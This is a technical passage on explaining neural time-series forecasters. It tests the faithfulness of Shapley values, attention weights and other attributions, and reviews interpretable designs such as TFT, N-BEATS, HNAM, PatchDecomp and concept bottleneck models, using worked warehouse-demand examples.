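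Domain knowledge can lead people to reject a correct explanation. When demand was 96 yesterday and 90 last week, the two-unit network forecasts 101.2. Measured from the mean, the Shapley values are −0.4 for yesterday and +1.6 for last week, so low demand last week raised the forecast. The arithmetic is right, and the network does raise its forecast in this range when last week's demand falls. A planner would reasonably call that absurd and might blame the attribution method, but the fault is in the network.

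## Testing whether attributions and attention weights describe the model

Attributions can add up to the right total without describing how the model works. When demand was 110 yesterday and 96 last week, the two-unit network's forecast was 6.4 above the mean. Someone who had never seen the network could credit 3.2 to each lag, and the total would be right. Researchers therefore test faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. They delete inputs to see how the forecast changes, build artificial series in which they know which values matter, or scramble the network's weights to see whether the explanation changes.

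### Deleting and restoring inputs

A deletion test replaces inputs with neutral values, starting with the one the attribution ranks highest, and measures how quickly the forecast changes. For the warehouse, Shapley values rank yesterday first. Setting yesterday's figure to 100 changes the forecast from 106.4 to 100.8, while setting last week's to 100 changes it only to 108.0, so the ranking passes. An insertion test starts with both lags at 100 and restores the highest-ranked first. Restoring yesterday's figure alone gives 108.0, which is 1.6 from the original forecast, while restoring last week's alone gives 100.8, which is 5.6 away. With hundreds of inputs, researchers plot the change in the forecast against the share of inputs deleted or restored and compare the area under the curve with that for a random order.

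These tests check how attributions rank the inputs, but not the amounts they assign. Integrated gradients give yesterday an attribution of 8.0 and Shapley values give it 6.8, but the curves are the same because both methods rank yesterday first.

A more serious weakness, which Shapley values share, is that the forecast may change because a partly deleted series looks unlike the training data, not because the deleted values mattered. One proposed remedy is to retrain the model after each deletion, but this tests the retrained models rather than the one the analyst wanted to understand.

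Filling the gaps with realistic values can again hide which input the model uses. The rule 100 + 1.2 × max(0, a) depends only on yesterday's deviation, a. When both lags are 110, a correct attribution therefore credits all 12 units to yesterday. If the test sets yesterday's figure to 100, the forecast falls by 12 and the attribution passes. If the test instead estimates yesterday's figure from last week's, it fills in 110, the forecast stays at 112, and the correct attribution looks no better than one that credits last week.

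Zhao and colleagues found that the choice of replacement for deleted values can reverse a result. They trained three types of forecaster on three datasets from three random starts, and ranked individual past values once by Shapley value and once with PAX-TS, which makes small local changes to the series. The Shapley ranking won 24 of the 27 comparisons when they replaced deleted values with the training mean, but only 3 when they used values predicted from the remaining data.

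The Shapley ranking did well when the mean replaced deleted values partly because of the scoring. The Shapley values here were shares of the reduction in error, so the ranking deleted helpful values first and left harmful ones in place. On weather data, half-deleted series produced worse forecasts than series with everything deleted. The test that filled gaps with predicted values was also flawed, because on the transformer-temperature data those values were sometimes less accurate than the mean. But even without that dataset, the Shapley ranking did better in only 5 of 18 comparisons with a ranking that deletes one value at a time. A deletion score from a single filling method is therefore weak evidence.

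### Artificial series with known answers

For *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), Ismail, Gunady and colleagues built 70 artificial datasets with 50 variables and 50 time steps. In the basic design, they chose a block of cells (a cell is one variable at one time step), raised its values in one class of series and lowered them in the other. They then trained two recurrent networks, a convolutional network and a transformer to tell the classes apart, so the benchmark tests classification, not forecasting. Because they knew the process that generated each series, they could replace deleted cells with new draws from it instead of an arbitrary constant.

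Gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP variants and deletion-based methods mostly found the right time steps, but gave high scores to almost every variable at those steps. For the warehouse, these methods would correctly pick out last Monday but give high scores to demand, temperature and the promotion flag alike, even if only the promotion mattered. The type of network affected the results more than the attribution method did. On a standard recurrent network, the methods' rankings were not clearly distinguishable from random ones.

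The benchmark also cast doubt on deletion tests. In most cases, the methods whose top-ranked cells caused the steepest loss of accuracy when deleted were the worst at finding the planted cells.

Ismail and colleagues proposed a two-step fix. The method first masks each whole time step and measures how much the attribution changes. It then masks one variable at a time at the steps that matter most, and multiplies the two scores. On the convolutional network, this raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 on one dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another, but it required much more computation. The maps were already accurate when the input had only one variable, so a model whose only input is past demand should largely avoid this confusion.

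A network may not use every cell that contains a planted signal. If ten cells contain the same information, the network may rely on only two, and an attribution that omits the other eight would describe the network correctly but score badly.

Later studies ran similar tests on forecasters. Zhao and colleagues planted one signal around step 9 of a 24-step window and another, in a different variable, around step 17. On a recurrent forecaster, their Shapley values put the centres at 9.4 and 16.4, and PAX-TS put them at 9.4 and 15.2. Hertel and colleagues used artificial load data to check SHAPformer. On the same data, standard SHAP sampling applied to an ordinary transformer misjudged the past load, the hour and the day of the week. Because this kind of test evaluates the network and the explanation together, the sampling may be at fault, or the transformer may have relied on different inputs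 from those that generated the data.

### Scrambling the weights

Another check is to replace the network's trained weights with random ones and compute the attribution again, as *READ* (2026) does for video models. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), a paper on image models, describes a variant that adds random noise to the layers. If the attribution hardly changes, it cannot depend much on what the network learned. For example, a method that only reported each lag's deviation from the mean would give 10 and −4 for the warehouse whatever the weights were.

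The check detects only methods whose output doesn't depend on the network's weights. Olden's formula, which multiplies the weights along each path, would pass easily, yet it was wrong for three of the four days in the earlier table.

### Results on a pretrained forecaster

In *NVExplain*, Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026) tested explanations of MOMENT, a time-series foundation model, by replacing the top-ranked lags with the mean. A step of the forecast horizon passed if the forecast moved by at least a minimum amount and by clearly more than when they replaced random or bottom-ranked lags. The table shows the percentage of the 72 steps that passed.

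| Ranking of lags | Transformer temperatures | Weather | Exchange rates | Influenza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.9 | 7.4 | 17.3 | 17.0 |
| Attention weights | 21.8 | 54.2 | 13.3 | 15.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.8 | 48.5 | 83.8 | 76.1 |
| TimeSHAP | 99.1 | 64.8 | 67.6 | 44.4 |
| Their own method | 99.1 | 96.3 | 88.9 | 67.1 |

Integrated gradients and TimeSHAP did far better than chance on every dataset, though neither was consistently better than the other. Attention weights did about as well as chance on two datasets and only slightly better on a third. On every dataset except the influenza data, deleting the lags with the least attention changed the forecast more than deleting the lags with the most.

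The last row deserves less trust. Li and colleagues call their results preliminary, and their method scores each lag with a running sum of terms that are never negative, so the scores can only rise or stay level from one end of the history to the other. In their example, the recent end scores highest. Listing the lags from newest to oldest would then give the same ranking without using the network, and they did not test this baseline. The method also could not rank a seven-day lag above both the six-day and eight-day lags, which an explanation of weekly demand would often need to do.

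Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, reports that attributions beat random orders in a deletion test on 30 grocery series. The paper is a small, single-author preprint with a placeholder where the link to the code should be, so it can't support strong conclusions. The gap varied widely, with an average of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.24, so a method that passes on average may still fail on the product a planner is asking about.

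### Would the forecast change if this input rose?

Planners often read a positive attribution as a sign that a higher input would raise the forecast. Suppose yesterday's demand is the only input and was 110, so its deviation a is 10. Consider two models:

- model A: 100 + 0.5 × a
- model B: 100 + max(0, a) − 2 × max(0, a − 7.5)

Both models forecast 105. With the mean as the baseline, any attribution whose values sum to the change in the forecast must assign 5 to yesterday's demand in both cases. But if yesterday's demand had been 111, model A would forecast 105.5 and model B only 104.

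Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this problem is general. Their theorems cover methods with two properties. The first is completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the model's forecast and its forecast for the reference input, or its average forecast if there are several reference inputs. The second is linearity: when the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution that its own function would receive. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

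The theorems also need two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around its present value, and the reference includes values outside the range of changes the analyst is asking about. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with a piecewise linear function outside it. Neural networks of moderate size generally meet this second condition, but linear models don't.

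Under these assumptions, for any attribution value and any behaviour near the present input, some model in the class has both. An attribution of 5 is therefore compatible with a forecast that would rise, fall or stay the same when the input changes slightly. If an analyst uses a rule based on attributions to tell rising forecasts from falling ones, its guaranteed accuracy on rising cases and its guaranteed accuracy on falling cases add up to at most 100%, a total that a coin toss also achieves.

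Shapley values meet both of the theorem's requirements, but meeting them does not make an attribution informative about changes to the input. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly summarize the theorem as a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

This is a worst-case result, and a particular trained forecaster may behave much better, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of the attribution disagreed with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained small networks on five tabular and three image datasets, none of them for forecasting, and tested whether the attributions could predict if raising an input by up to 10% of its range would raise the output more than lowering it would. SHAP and integrated gradients did about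 as well as guessing in almost all cases. Gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

A simpler reason for part of the experimental result is probably that an attribution's sign depends partly on whether the input is above or below its reference. Under the warehouse's linear rule, last week's 90 units receive an attribution of −3 because they are below the mean, although raising them would raise the forecast. The experiment used the attribution's sign without correcting for this. Integrated gradients generally did better when the reference was each input's minimum, which no input can be below. Even so, correcting the sign does not always give the right direction. For model B, dividing the attribution of 5 by the deviation of 10 gives a slope of 0.5, but the actual slope at 110 is −1.

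The gradient accurately describes how the forecast responds to a small enough change in an input. For a larger change, the analyst can change the input and run the model again, which is essentially what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. With 120 units yesterday instead of 110, the two-unit network forecasts 114.4 instead of 106.4. This check takes one extra run, but ruling out any sensitivity over a whole range takes many more. In Bilodeau and colleagues' example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a sensitive model over 90% of the time. A holiday flag falls outside the theorems as stated, but it has only two values, so switching it once shows whether it affects a given forecast.

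### When two methods disagree

Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. This disagreement is a concern only if the methods were meant to calculate the same thing.

Two attribution methods can give different results and both be correct. The earlier Shapley values of 6.8 and 9.2 for yesterday's demand differ because they replace a missing lag in different ways. Results can also differ because one method divides the forecast among the inputs and the other divides the error, because the methods group the inputs differently, or because one removes inputs one at a time while the other averages over combinations. The planner should choose the method that fits the question. For example, someone who wants to know what would happen if yesterday's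 figure failed to arrive should replace it with the value that the system would actually substitute.

If two programs use the same reference, groups, output and definition but still report 6.8 and 6.1, at least one of them is wrong or has sampled too few combinations. With two lags, an analyst can compute the exact values from four runs of the model. For larger models, an analyst can test both programs on a linear forecaster, where the correct Shapley value is the slope times the input's deviation from the reference. Zhao and colleagues did this with DLinear on three datasets. Their main estimator reproduced the correct values, while a faster approximation based on a graph of related inputs made errors, and its values had correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 with the correct ones.

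Agreement between attribution methods is weaker evidence that they describe the model than it seems, because two methods that both replace missing values with the mean can make the same error when the resulting series is unrealistic.

### The weights inside the Temporal Fusion Transformer

To produce a forecast, some networks calculate weights that look like an explanation of it. The best-known example in forecasting is the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT), which Lim, Arik and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*.

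At each time step, TFT turns every variable into a list of numbers. A small network reads all the lists together and gives each variable a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Each variable's list also passes through a small network of its own. TFT then adds up the results:

combined input = Σ vⱼ × (processed list for variable j)

where vⱼ is the selection weight of variable j. A large weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution. If demand has a weight of 0.8 and a processed value of 5, it adds 4 to the sum. Temperature, with a weight of 0.2 and a processed value of 30, adds 6.

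The combined inputs go through a recurrent layer and then an attention layer. An ordinary transformer has several attention heads, each with its own weights over the past and its own transformation of the past values. Suppose one head gives last Monday a weight of 0.6 and turns its value into 1, while another gives it 0.2 and turns its value into −3. The contributions, 0.6 and −0.6, cancel, although the average weight is 0.4. In TFT all heads share one transformation, so the layer's output depends only on the average weights:

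attention output = (average weights over the heads) × (shared values)

If the shared value is 1, last Monday contributes 0.4, and an analyst can read the weight as its share in this layer.

Lim and colleagues used the weights to describe what TFT had learned. On grocery sales, sales had the highest median selection weight among past inputs, at 0.324. Among inputs known in advance, national holidays had 0.220 and promotions 0.170. The attention weights had daily peaks for electricity and road traffic, and weaker weekly peaks for groceries. For the volatility of the S&P 500 share index, the attention pattern moved far from its average around the 2008 financial crisis, and Lim and colleagues interpreted this as a change of regime.

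These patterns are plausible, but the grocery weights are easy to misread. The day of the week had a median weight of only 0.007 among past inputs, even though the attention had a weekly pattern. TFT could get the weekly cycle from past sales or from the calendar of future days, so the small weight doesn't mean weekdays were unimportant.

The layers around the attention layer make its weights even harder to interpret. The recurrent layer runs first, so the list for last Monday already contains information from earlier days. Information also bypasses the attention layer through a separate connection, which the attention weights do not cover.

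Hertel and colleagues compared TFT's selection weights with the correct importances on their artificial load data. Neither the weights on past inputs nor those on future inputs matched, and no weighted sum of the two did either. TFT was as accurate as the ordinary transformer on these data, so poor forecasting doesn't explain the mismatch. TFT also gave some weight to two variables of pure noise, but softmax never outputs exactly zero, so a little weight on noise is unavoidable. The mismatch on the real inputs is more informative. However, the correct importances were SHAP values, which measure effects on the forecast in units that selection weights don't share.

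Other readable designs besides TFT have this problem. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports poor faithfulness for the built-in explanations of existing interpretable forecasters.

### The dispute over attention

The debate over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions began with models of text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) searched, for each input to a trained model, for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the real ones but left the output almost unchanged, and they often found them. They argued that the real weights can't be singled out as the explanation for a prediction if attention to quite different words gives the same one. The real weights also tended not to correlate with other measures of word importance.

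Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that an explanation need not be the only possible one. They also objected that the search chose new weights separately for each input, whereas a real model must produce all its weights with one learned rule. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) summarizes their finding that the alternative weights performed less reliably than the learned ones.

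Alternatives are also easier to find for some models and tasks than for others. In *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), they were harder to find after the researchers added a word-prediction objective to training. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) could not produce them for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

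If the warehouse's demand was 110 at both lags, an attention layer that averages them outputs 110 whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or the reverse. The layer did use its weights, as defenders of attention would point out, but a planner who concluded that yesterday mattered nine times as much as last week would be wrong, because swapping the weights doesn't change the output. Neighbouring values in a time series are often similar, so this situation is probably common in forecasting.

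Evidence from forecasting models mostly supports the critics. *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak* (2026) studied a model of electricity load in Panama that attends to the 24 hours it is about to forecast. Over 31 days, the forecast identified the exact hour of peak load 51.6% of the time, with a median error of 0 hours. The hour with the most attention was never the peak hour and missed it by a median of 5 hours. Attention near the observed peak was only 1.16 times what equal weights would give.

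The attention weights became almost equal when the researchers replaced the weather forecasts with average values, so the model was evidently attending to variation in the weather. A user who treated the weights as a guide to the peak would misread them.

Some forecasters may not need attention. *Why Attention Fails* (2025) replaced the attention weights in PatchTST with fixed patterns. On ETTh1, 96 steps ahead, the original had an MSE of 0.404. Letting each patch attend only to itself gave 0.381, removing the attention output gave 0.384, and equal weights gave 0.392. This shows that PatchTST can forecast these data without learned attention, though the original model may still use it. TFT seems to need attention more. Replacing its attention with learned weights that stay the same for every input was among the changes that reduced accuracy most in tests by Lim and colleagues.

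*CVTA* (2026), which introduces a model for irregularly sampled series, reaches a more favourable conclusion. The researchers set selected attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest and measured the change in error. Removing the three variables with the least attention had almost no effect, which they took as evidence that the weights are faithful. But a variable whose weight is already close to zero adds little to a weighted average, so removing it would rarely change much. A stricter test would change those variables in the input, because they could also affect the forecast through other layers and through the attention given to the rest of the input.

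## Forecasting networks built to be readable

The selection weights in the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) are hard to interpret because later layers mix the inputs again before producing the forecast. A designer can avoid this by making the last step a plain sum, so that an analyst can see each part of the forecast in units of demand. Another approach is to have the model first estimate quantities that already have names, such as overheating, and then compute the forecast from them.

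### Trend plus season

Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2019), in *N-BEATS*, built a forecasting network out of blocks. In each block, four layers of neurons turn a window of past values into a few coefficients, and the block uses these to weight a set of curves over the horizon:

block forecast = θ₁v₁ + θ₂v₂ + …

Here each v is a curve and each θ is its coefficient. The block uses a second set of coefficients to reconstruct the part of the window it has accounted for. The next block receives what is left, and the final forecast is the sum of the block forecasts.

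In the generic version, training also chooses the curves, and the researchers saw no structure in the results. The interpretable version fixes the curves in advance. Its trend blocks can produce only a polynomial of low degree, and its seasonal blocks only sines and cosines that complete a whole number of cycles within the horizon:

trend = θ₀ + θ₁t + θ₂t²

season = Σ [aᵢ cos(2πit) + bᵢ sin(2πit)]

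Time t runs from 0 to just under 1 over the forecast period. Suppose the warehouse's planner wants a seven-day forecast, the trend coefficients are 100, 7 and 0, and the only seasonal term is 8 cos(2πt). The trend starts at 100 and rises by one unit a day. The season adds 8.0 on the first day and 5.0 on the second, then subtracts 1.8 on the third and 7.2 on the fourth. The first four forecasts are 108.0, 106.0, 100.2 and 95.8, and the planner can see that demand falls because of the season while the underlying level rises.

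Fixing the curves barely reduced accuracy. On the M4 competition's 100,000 series, the interpretable version had an error of 0.798 relative to a seasonally adjusted naive forecast, compared with 0.797 for the generic version and 0.821 for the competition's winner. It was slightly better than the generic version on the older M3 data (12.43% error against 12.47%) and slightly worse on tourism data (18.97% against 18.47%).

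However, these results come from the median forecast of 180 networks, and the median trend and median seasonal effect may not add up to the median forecast. Suppose three networks forecast trends of 100, 104 and 110 with seasonal effects of 8, 0 and 1. Their forecasts are 108, 104 and 111, so the median is 108, but the median trend plus the median seasonal effect is 105. A user who wants the parts to add up would have to average the networks' outputs or use just one network.

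The part of the forecast labeled "season" also doesn't have to repeat from week to week. Over a 14-day horizon, the seasonal blocks combine 13 independent curves to fit 14 values, so they can produce almost any pattern. Trend and seasonal blocks can also both produce a constant, so a network could put a level of 100 entirely in the trend, or 60 in the trend and 40 in the season, and make the same forecast. In the examples that Oreshkin and colleagues plotted, the trends were smooth and the seasons cyclical, so the split seems to work in practice, but training optimizes only the sum of the two parts.

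The planner also can't tell why the trend coefficient is 7, because four layers of neurons compute it from the whole window. The model has no separate component for promotions, so a promotion's effect is mixed into the trend and seasonal components. De Felice and colleagues similarly criticize such components as general statistical shapes that need not match the concepts an expert uses.

### A level plus the effects of known events

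Retail planners often start from a normal level of sales and add something for a promotion or a holiday. A neural additive model has roughly this form. It gives each input a small network of its own and adds up the outputs, but this means that a promotion can't have a larger effect on a Saturday than on a Tuesday. The hierarchical version (HNAM) that Feddersen and Cleophas (2024), in *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts*, designed for retail allows some of these interactions:

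forecast = level + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …

The level depends only on past data, product and store attributes, and the date. Each x is a covariate's value on that day, such as 1 for a promotion or the percentage by which the price differs from its recent average. A separate attention network computes each coefficient c. The user orders the covariates, for example as weekday, price, promotion, holiday. Each coefficient can depend on its own covariate and those before it, so the promotion coefficient can vary by weekday, but the weekday coefficient can't depend on promotions.

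The order of the covariates affects the explanation. Suppose the warehouse ships 100 units on an ordinary day, 108 on a Monday, 120 on an ordinary day with a promotion and 140 on a Monday with a promotion, which is 40 more than on an ordinary day. If weekday comes first, Monday always adds 8, so the promotion accounts for the other 32. If promotion comes first, it always adds 20, and Monday accounts for the other 20. Shapley values would average the two orders, attributing 14 units to Monday and 26 to the promotion. Feddersen and Cleophas suggest starting with the covariates that occur most often, which limits the number of interactions.

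They tested HNAM on 701 daily series from three retailers, forecasting up to two weeks ahead. The table gives the mean absolute error in units of each series' standard deviation:

| Data | HNAM | TFT | Exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | 0.571 | 0.601 | 0.748 |
| Favorita (Ecuador) | 0.430 | 0.413 | 0.591 |
| A medium-sized retailer | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.647 |

HNAM was about as accurate as TFT and took 30% to 53% as long to train. But the researchers left TFT mostly at its default settings. They also chose products with high, steady sales, so the results may not hold for slow-moving items.

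The additive form also causes particular errors. On a day without a promotion, HNAM multiplies the promotion coefficient by zero, even if there was a promotion the day before. In one Favorita example, sales stayed high on a single day without a promotion between promotion days. TFT predicted this, but HNAM couldn't. A user could add a covariate for "promotion yesterday", but they would have to foresee the need for it.

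Feddersen and Cleophas acknowledge that the networks that produce HNAM's coefficients remain opaque. They compare this to people, who explain the world in simple terms without access to the neurological processes behind their thinking. This comparison is not very reassuring, since people's accounts of their own reasoning can be wrong. HNAM's effects do at least add up to its forecast, but they are not necessarily causal.

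### A contribution from each patch

HNAM does not show which past sales produced the level. Tomioka and Yoshimura (2026), in *PatchDecomp*, designed a network that does. It rescales each variable, cuts it into patches, such as one day of hourly values, and passes every patch separately through the same small network. A single attention layer then combines the patches, and every later step is linear, so the forecast for any hour splits exactly into one contribution per patch:

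forecast = μ + σ × (contribution₁ + contribution₂ + …)

contributionₚ = aₚ × uₚ + bₚ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation used in the rescaling, aₚ is the attention weight on patch p, and uₚ and bₚ depend only on that patch. With several attention heads, the first term is a sum over heads. A user can see, for example, how much yesterday's electricity prices and tomorrow's expected demand each added to a price forecast. An ordinary transformer mixes the patches over several layers, so its forecast can't be separated this way.

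The sum is exact, but a contribution can change when its own patch doesn't, because the attention weights must sum to one. Suppose last week and the week before each have a weight of 0.5, and u is 4 for last week. Ignoring b, last week contributes 0.5 × 4 = 2. If different data in the older week raise that week's weight to 0.75, last week's weight falls to 0.25 and its contribution falls to 1. μ and σ also depend on the whole window.

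PatchDecomp's accuracy varied a lot between datasets. For forecasts 192 steps ahead on ETTh1, which records the temperatures of electrical transformers hourly, its MSE was 0.383, compared with 0.415 for PatchTST and 0.404 for DLinear. On ETTm1, which has readings every 15 minutes, its MSE was 0.569, compared with 0.356 for PatchTST and 0.333 for DLinear. The higher error on ETTm1 was probably due more to the training set-up than to the design, because Zheng and colleagues later trained their own version and found it about as accurate as PatchTST on that dataset. On electricity prices, PatchDecomp had the lowest MSE in two of five markets, and TFT had the lowest in the other three.

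To check the contributions, Tomioka and Yoshimura replaced the highest-ranked patches with average values. In all five markets, this changed the forecast more than replacing random patches did. The forecast also changed more than TFT's did when they replaced TFT's highest-ranked inputs, but that comparison is less informative because one model may react more strongly to any change.

Zheng and colleagues ran a stricter test. They measured how much a model's forecast changed when they deleted its highest-ranked inputs, and how much it changed when they kept only those inputs. The score is the first change minus the second, divided by the change when all inputs are deleted. An ideal explanation scores about 1. With the top 14% to 20% of inputs counted as highest-ranked, PatchDecomp scored −0.21 on ETTh1, −0.17 on ETTm1 and 0.41 on weather data.

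An exact decomposition can score below zero, probably because its contributions have no reference input. The network adds a code for each patch's position, so even a patch of average values contributes something, and replacing a patch with its average leaves that part in place. The test also favours models that rely on few inputs. DLinear's weights give the exact contribution of every past value, yet DLinear scored only 0.39 on ETTh1 because its forecast draws on the whole window. A low score means that the top-ranked inputs summarise the forecast poorly, but it doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong.

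PatchDecomp also can't show the effect of fixed attributes, such as a product's category, because it adds them to the encoding of every patch.

### A regular cycle plus selected deviations

Zheng and colleagues designed their own network, IB-Forecast, to rely on few inputs. It learns a typical cycle, such as the average shape of a week, and subtracts it from the rescaled window. A second network then opens or closes a gate on each patch of what remains:

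deviation = (window − μ)/σ − cycle

forecast = μ + σ × (next cycle + f(mask × deviation))

The mask is 1 where a gate is open and 0 where it is closed, and f is the network that forecasts future deviations. Suppose the warehouse's window has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the learned value for Mondays is 0.8, so a normal Monday is 108. Last Monday the warehouse shipped 118, a deviation of 1. The network f receives that 1 if the gate is open, but if the gate is closed it receives 0, as though the day had been a normal Monday. If f then returns 0.3 for next Monday, the forecast is 100 + 10 × (0.8 + 0.3) = 111. The planner can read the level, the weekly cycle and the list of unusual patches that the forecast used.

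During training, a penalty keeps the share of open gates close to a budget the user chooses. With a budget of 20%, between 14% and 20% of the gates were open on the three datasets in the explanation tests. The mask scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on the deletion test, higher than every method Zheng and colleagues applied to the trained network. But the test suited the design, because it deleted values by resetting them to the learned cycle, as a closed gate does.

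The next table gives the average MSE over five datasets and four horizons:

| Model | Type | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| TQNet | opaque | 0.343 |
| IB-Forecast | readable | 0.344 |
| CycleNet | opaque | 0.347 |
| PatchTST | opaque | 0.356 |
| PatchDecomp | readable | 0.358 |
| iTransformer | opaque | 0.358 |
| DLinear | readable | 0.407 |
| TFT | partly readable | 0.420 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that their explanations are faithful and don't reduce accuracy. But according to their implementation notes, they applied the 20% budget only in the explanation studies, so the accuracy in the table and the sparse masks come from different settings. When they removed the budget on ETTh1, every gate opened, so the mask no longer showed which inputs mattered. Their comparison of budgets gives a better idea of how much accuracy is lost. With 13% to 20% of the input, MSE was up to 3.5% higher than with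 all of it, and mean absolute error was up to about 6% higher, which many users would accept.

Accuracy also did not drop when the explanation failed. In one variant, the researchers gave the readout f all the deviations regardless of the mask. Every gate closed, so the explanation was empty, but the MSE on ETTh1 was 0.382, slightly better than the full model's 0.388.

Excluded values can still influence the forecast once the level, scale and cycle are fixed, contrary to another claim by Zheng and colleagues, because the network that sets the gates receives every deviation. Suppose it opens Monday's gate only when Tuesday was busy. Even if Tuesday's gate stays closed, Tuesday's demand affects the forecast by determining whether Monday's deviation gets through. The mask also shows only where the information came from, not how f uses it. On weather data, f was a multilayer network, which is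 no easier to read than any other.

### Passing the forecast through named concepts

Readable rules are of limited use if nobody knows what their terms mean. *Fuzzy-MoE* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) combines several small forecasting networks, called experts, using rules such as "if z₁ is near 0.7 and z₂ is near −0.2, use expert 3". A bell curve centred on 0.7 gives the degree to which z₁ meets its condition, and the rule's strength is the product of the degrees for all its conditions. Anyone can check this arithmetic, but z₁ and z₂ are outputs of another learned network, so a planner can't know what a z₁ of 0.7 means for demand.

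A concept bottleneck model uses named quantities instead. Koh and colleagues proposed the standard form in 2020, and most applications have been to images. The model predicts the concepts from the input and then the outcome from the concepts alone:

P(outcome, concepts | input) = P(outcome | concepts) × P(concepts | input)

The model would estimate two concepts, overheating and thermal stress, from a machine's temperature readings and use them to calculate the risk of failure. If the engineer monitoring the machine knows that a faulty sensor caused the overheating signal, they can set that concept to zero and see the corrected risk.

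van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (2024), in *Enforcing Interpretability in Time Series Transformers*, adapted the idea to Autoformer, a transformer that separates trend from season. They divided one of its layers into three components. Training pushes one component to resemble the forecasts of a simple autoregression and another to resemble the hour of the day, while the third is free to represent anything. The loss is

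loss = (1 − α) × MSE + α × (1 − average similarity)

with α = 0.3. The similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, runs from 0 to 1. It records how alike each pair of examples is in the component and in the concept, and compares the two patterns. A component can score 1 while representing the hour in a rescaled or rotated form, so an analyst can't necessarily read "3 p.m." from its numbers. The researchers also removed the shortcut that normally carries information around this part of the network.

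They placed the bottleneck either in the attention heads or in the feed-forward part of the layer, and measured MSE on six datasets:

| Data | No bottleneck | Attention bottleneck | Feed-forward bottleneck | Autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.280 | 0.231 | 0.207 | 0.497 |
| Traffic | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.393 | 0.420 |
| Weather | 0.269 | 0.290 | 0.271 | 0.006 |
| Illness | 3.405 | 3.586 | 3.661 | 1.027 |
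| Exchange rates | 0.152 | 0.195 | 0.155 | 0.082 |
| Transformer temperatures | 0.155 | 0.177 | 0.174 | 0.034 |

van Sprang and colleagues conclude that overall performance is unaffected, but the table is more mixed than that. The bottlenecks helped on electricity, while the attention version raised the error by 28% on exchange rates and both versions raised it by 12% to 14% on transformer temperatures. The feed-forward result for traffic may be a misprint, since the mean absolute error barely changed (0.377 against 0.387).

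The autoregression had the lowest error on four of the datasets, which the researchers attribute to linear relationships in the data. Its error on the weather data was about a fortieth of the other models', so it may have been tested on a different task. DLinear, which is also linear, had no such advantage on weather data in Zheng and colleagues' comparison. If the figures are right, the autoregression is a better choice than the transformer for readable forecasts on these datasets.

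On electricity data, the attention bottleneck's time component had a similarity of 0.99 with the hour of the day, but its autoregressive component had a similarity of only 0.58 with the autoregression. The feed-forward bottleneck's similarities were 0.77 and 0.61. The free component seemed to represent rapid variations, such as a second, lower daily peak.

van Sprang and colleagues then tested whether they could correct the model through a concept. They shifted the electricity data's timestamps by up to 23 hours, which misled the model about the time of day, and replaced the time component's values with those it would have had under the correct timestamps. With the feed-forward bottleneck, this reduced the error for every shift and nearly restored the original accuracy. With the attention bottleneck, it made forecasts worse for small shifts, even though that time component matched the hour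 more closely. High similarity to a concept therefore doesn't guarantee that changing the component will have the intended effect.

The repair has little practical use by itself, because someone who knows the size of the shift could just correct the timestamps. It is more useful as evidence about where the network stores information. Changing one component of the feed-forward bottleneck nearly undid the error, so the other two probably carried little information about the time of day.

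### Matching the expert's variables and mechanisms

A model can use the hour of the day and an autoregression for almost any series, but an engineer does not think about a machine in those terms. De Felice and colleagues want a model's internal variables to equal the expert's concepts, given the data so far. They also want its mechanisms, the relations between those variables, to belong to a set the expert would accept. For example, an expert might require that more thermal stress never leads to less wear.

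In time series models, unlike image models, concepts must keep their meaning as the model projects them forward. Suppose a model's value for stress on a machine is correct today, but each update wrongly reduces it by 5%. After ten steps the value is 40% too low, yet the engineer still sees it labeled "stress". The requirement applies only to concepts that the model forecasts, not to those that only describe the present, such as whether the machine is overheating now.

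De Felice and colleagues sketch such a model for the engineer:

overheating now = 1 if the temperature is above a threshold, otherwise 0

stress now = network(temperatures so far)

next stress = g(stress now)

next wear = f(stress now)

failure score = weighted sum of overheating now, next stress and next wear

Heat damage is irreversible, so g(s) must be at least s. They suggest making g non-decreasing instead, which doesn't guarantee this. For example, g(s) = 0.5s is non-decreasing, because more stress now means more stress later, but it halves the stress at every step. The mistake is easy to correct, but it shows that translating an expert's knowledge into a constraint takes care even when the function has a single input.

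To train a model of this kind, they propose a loss with three parts:

L = α L_task + β L_concept + γ L_prop

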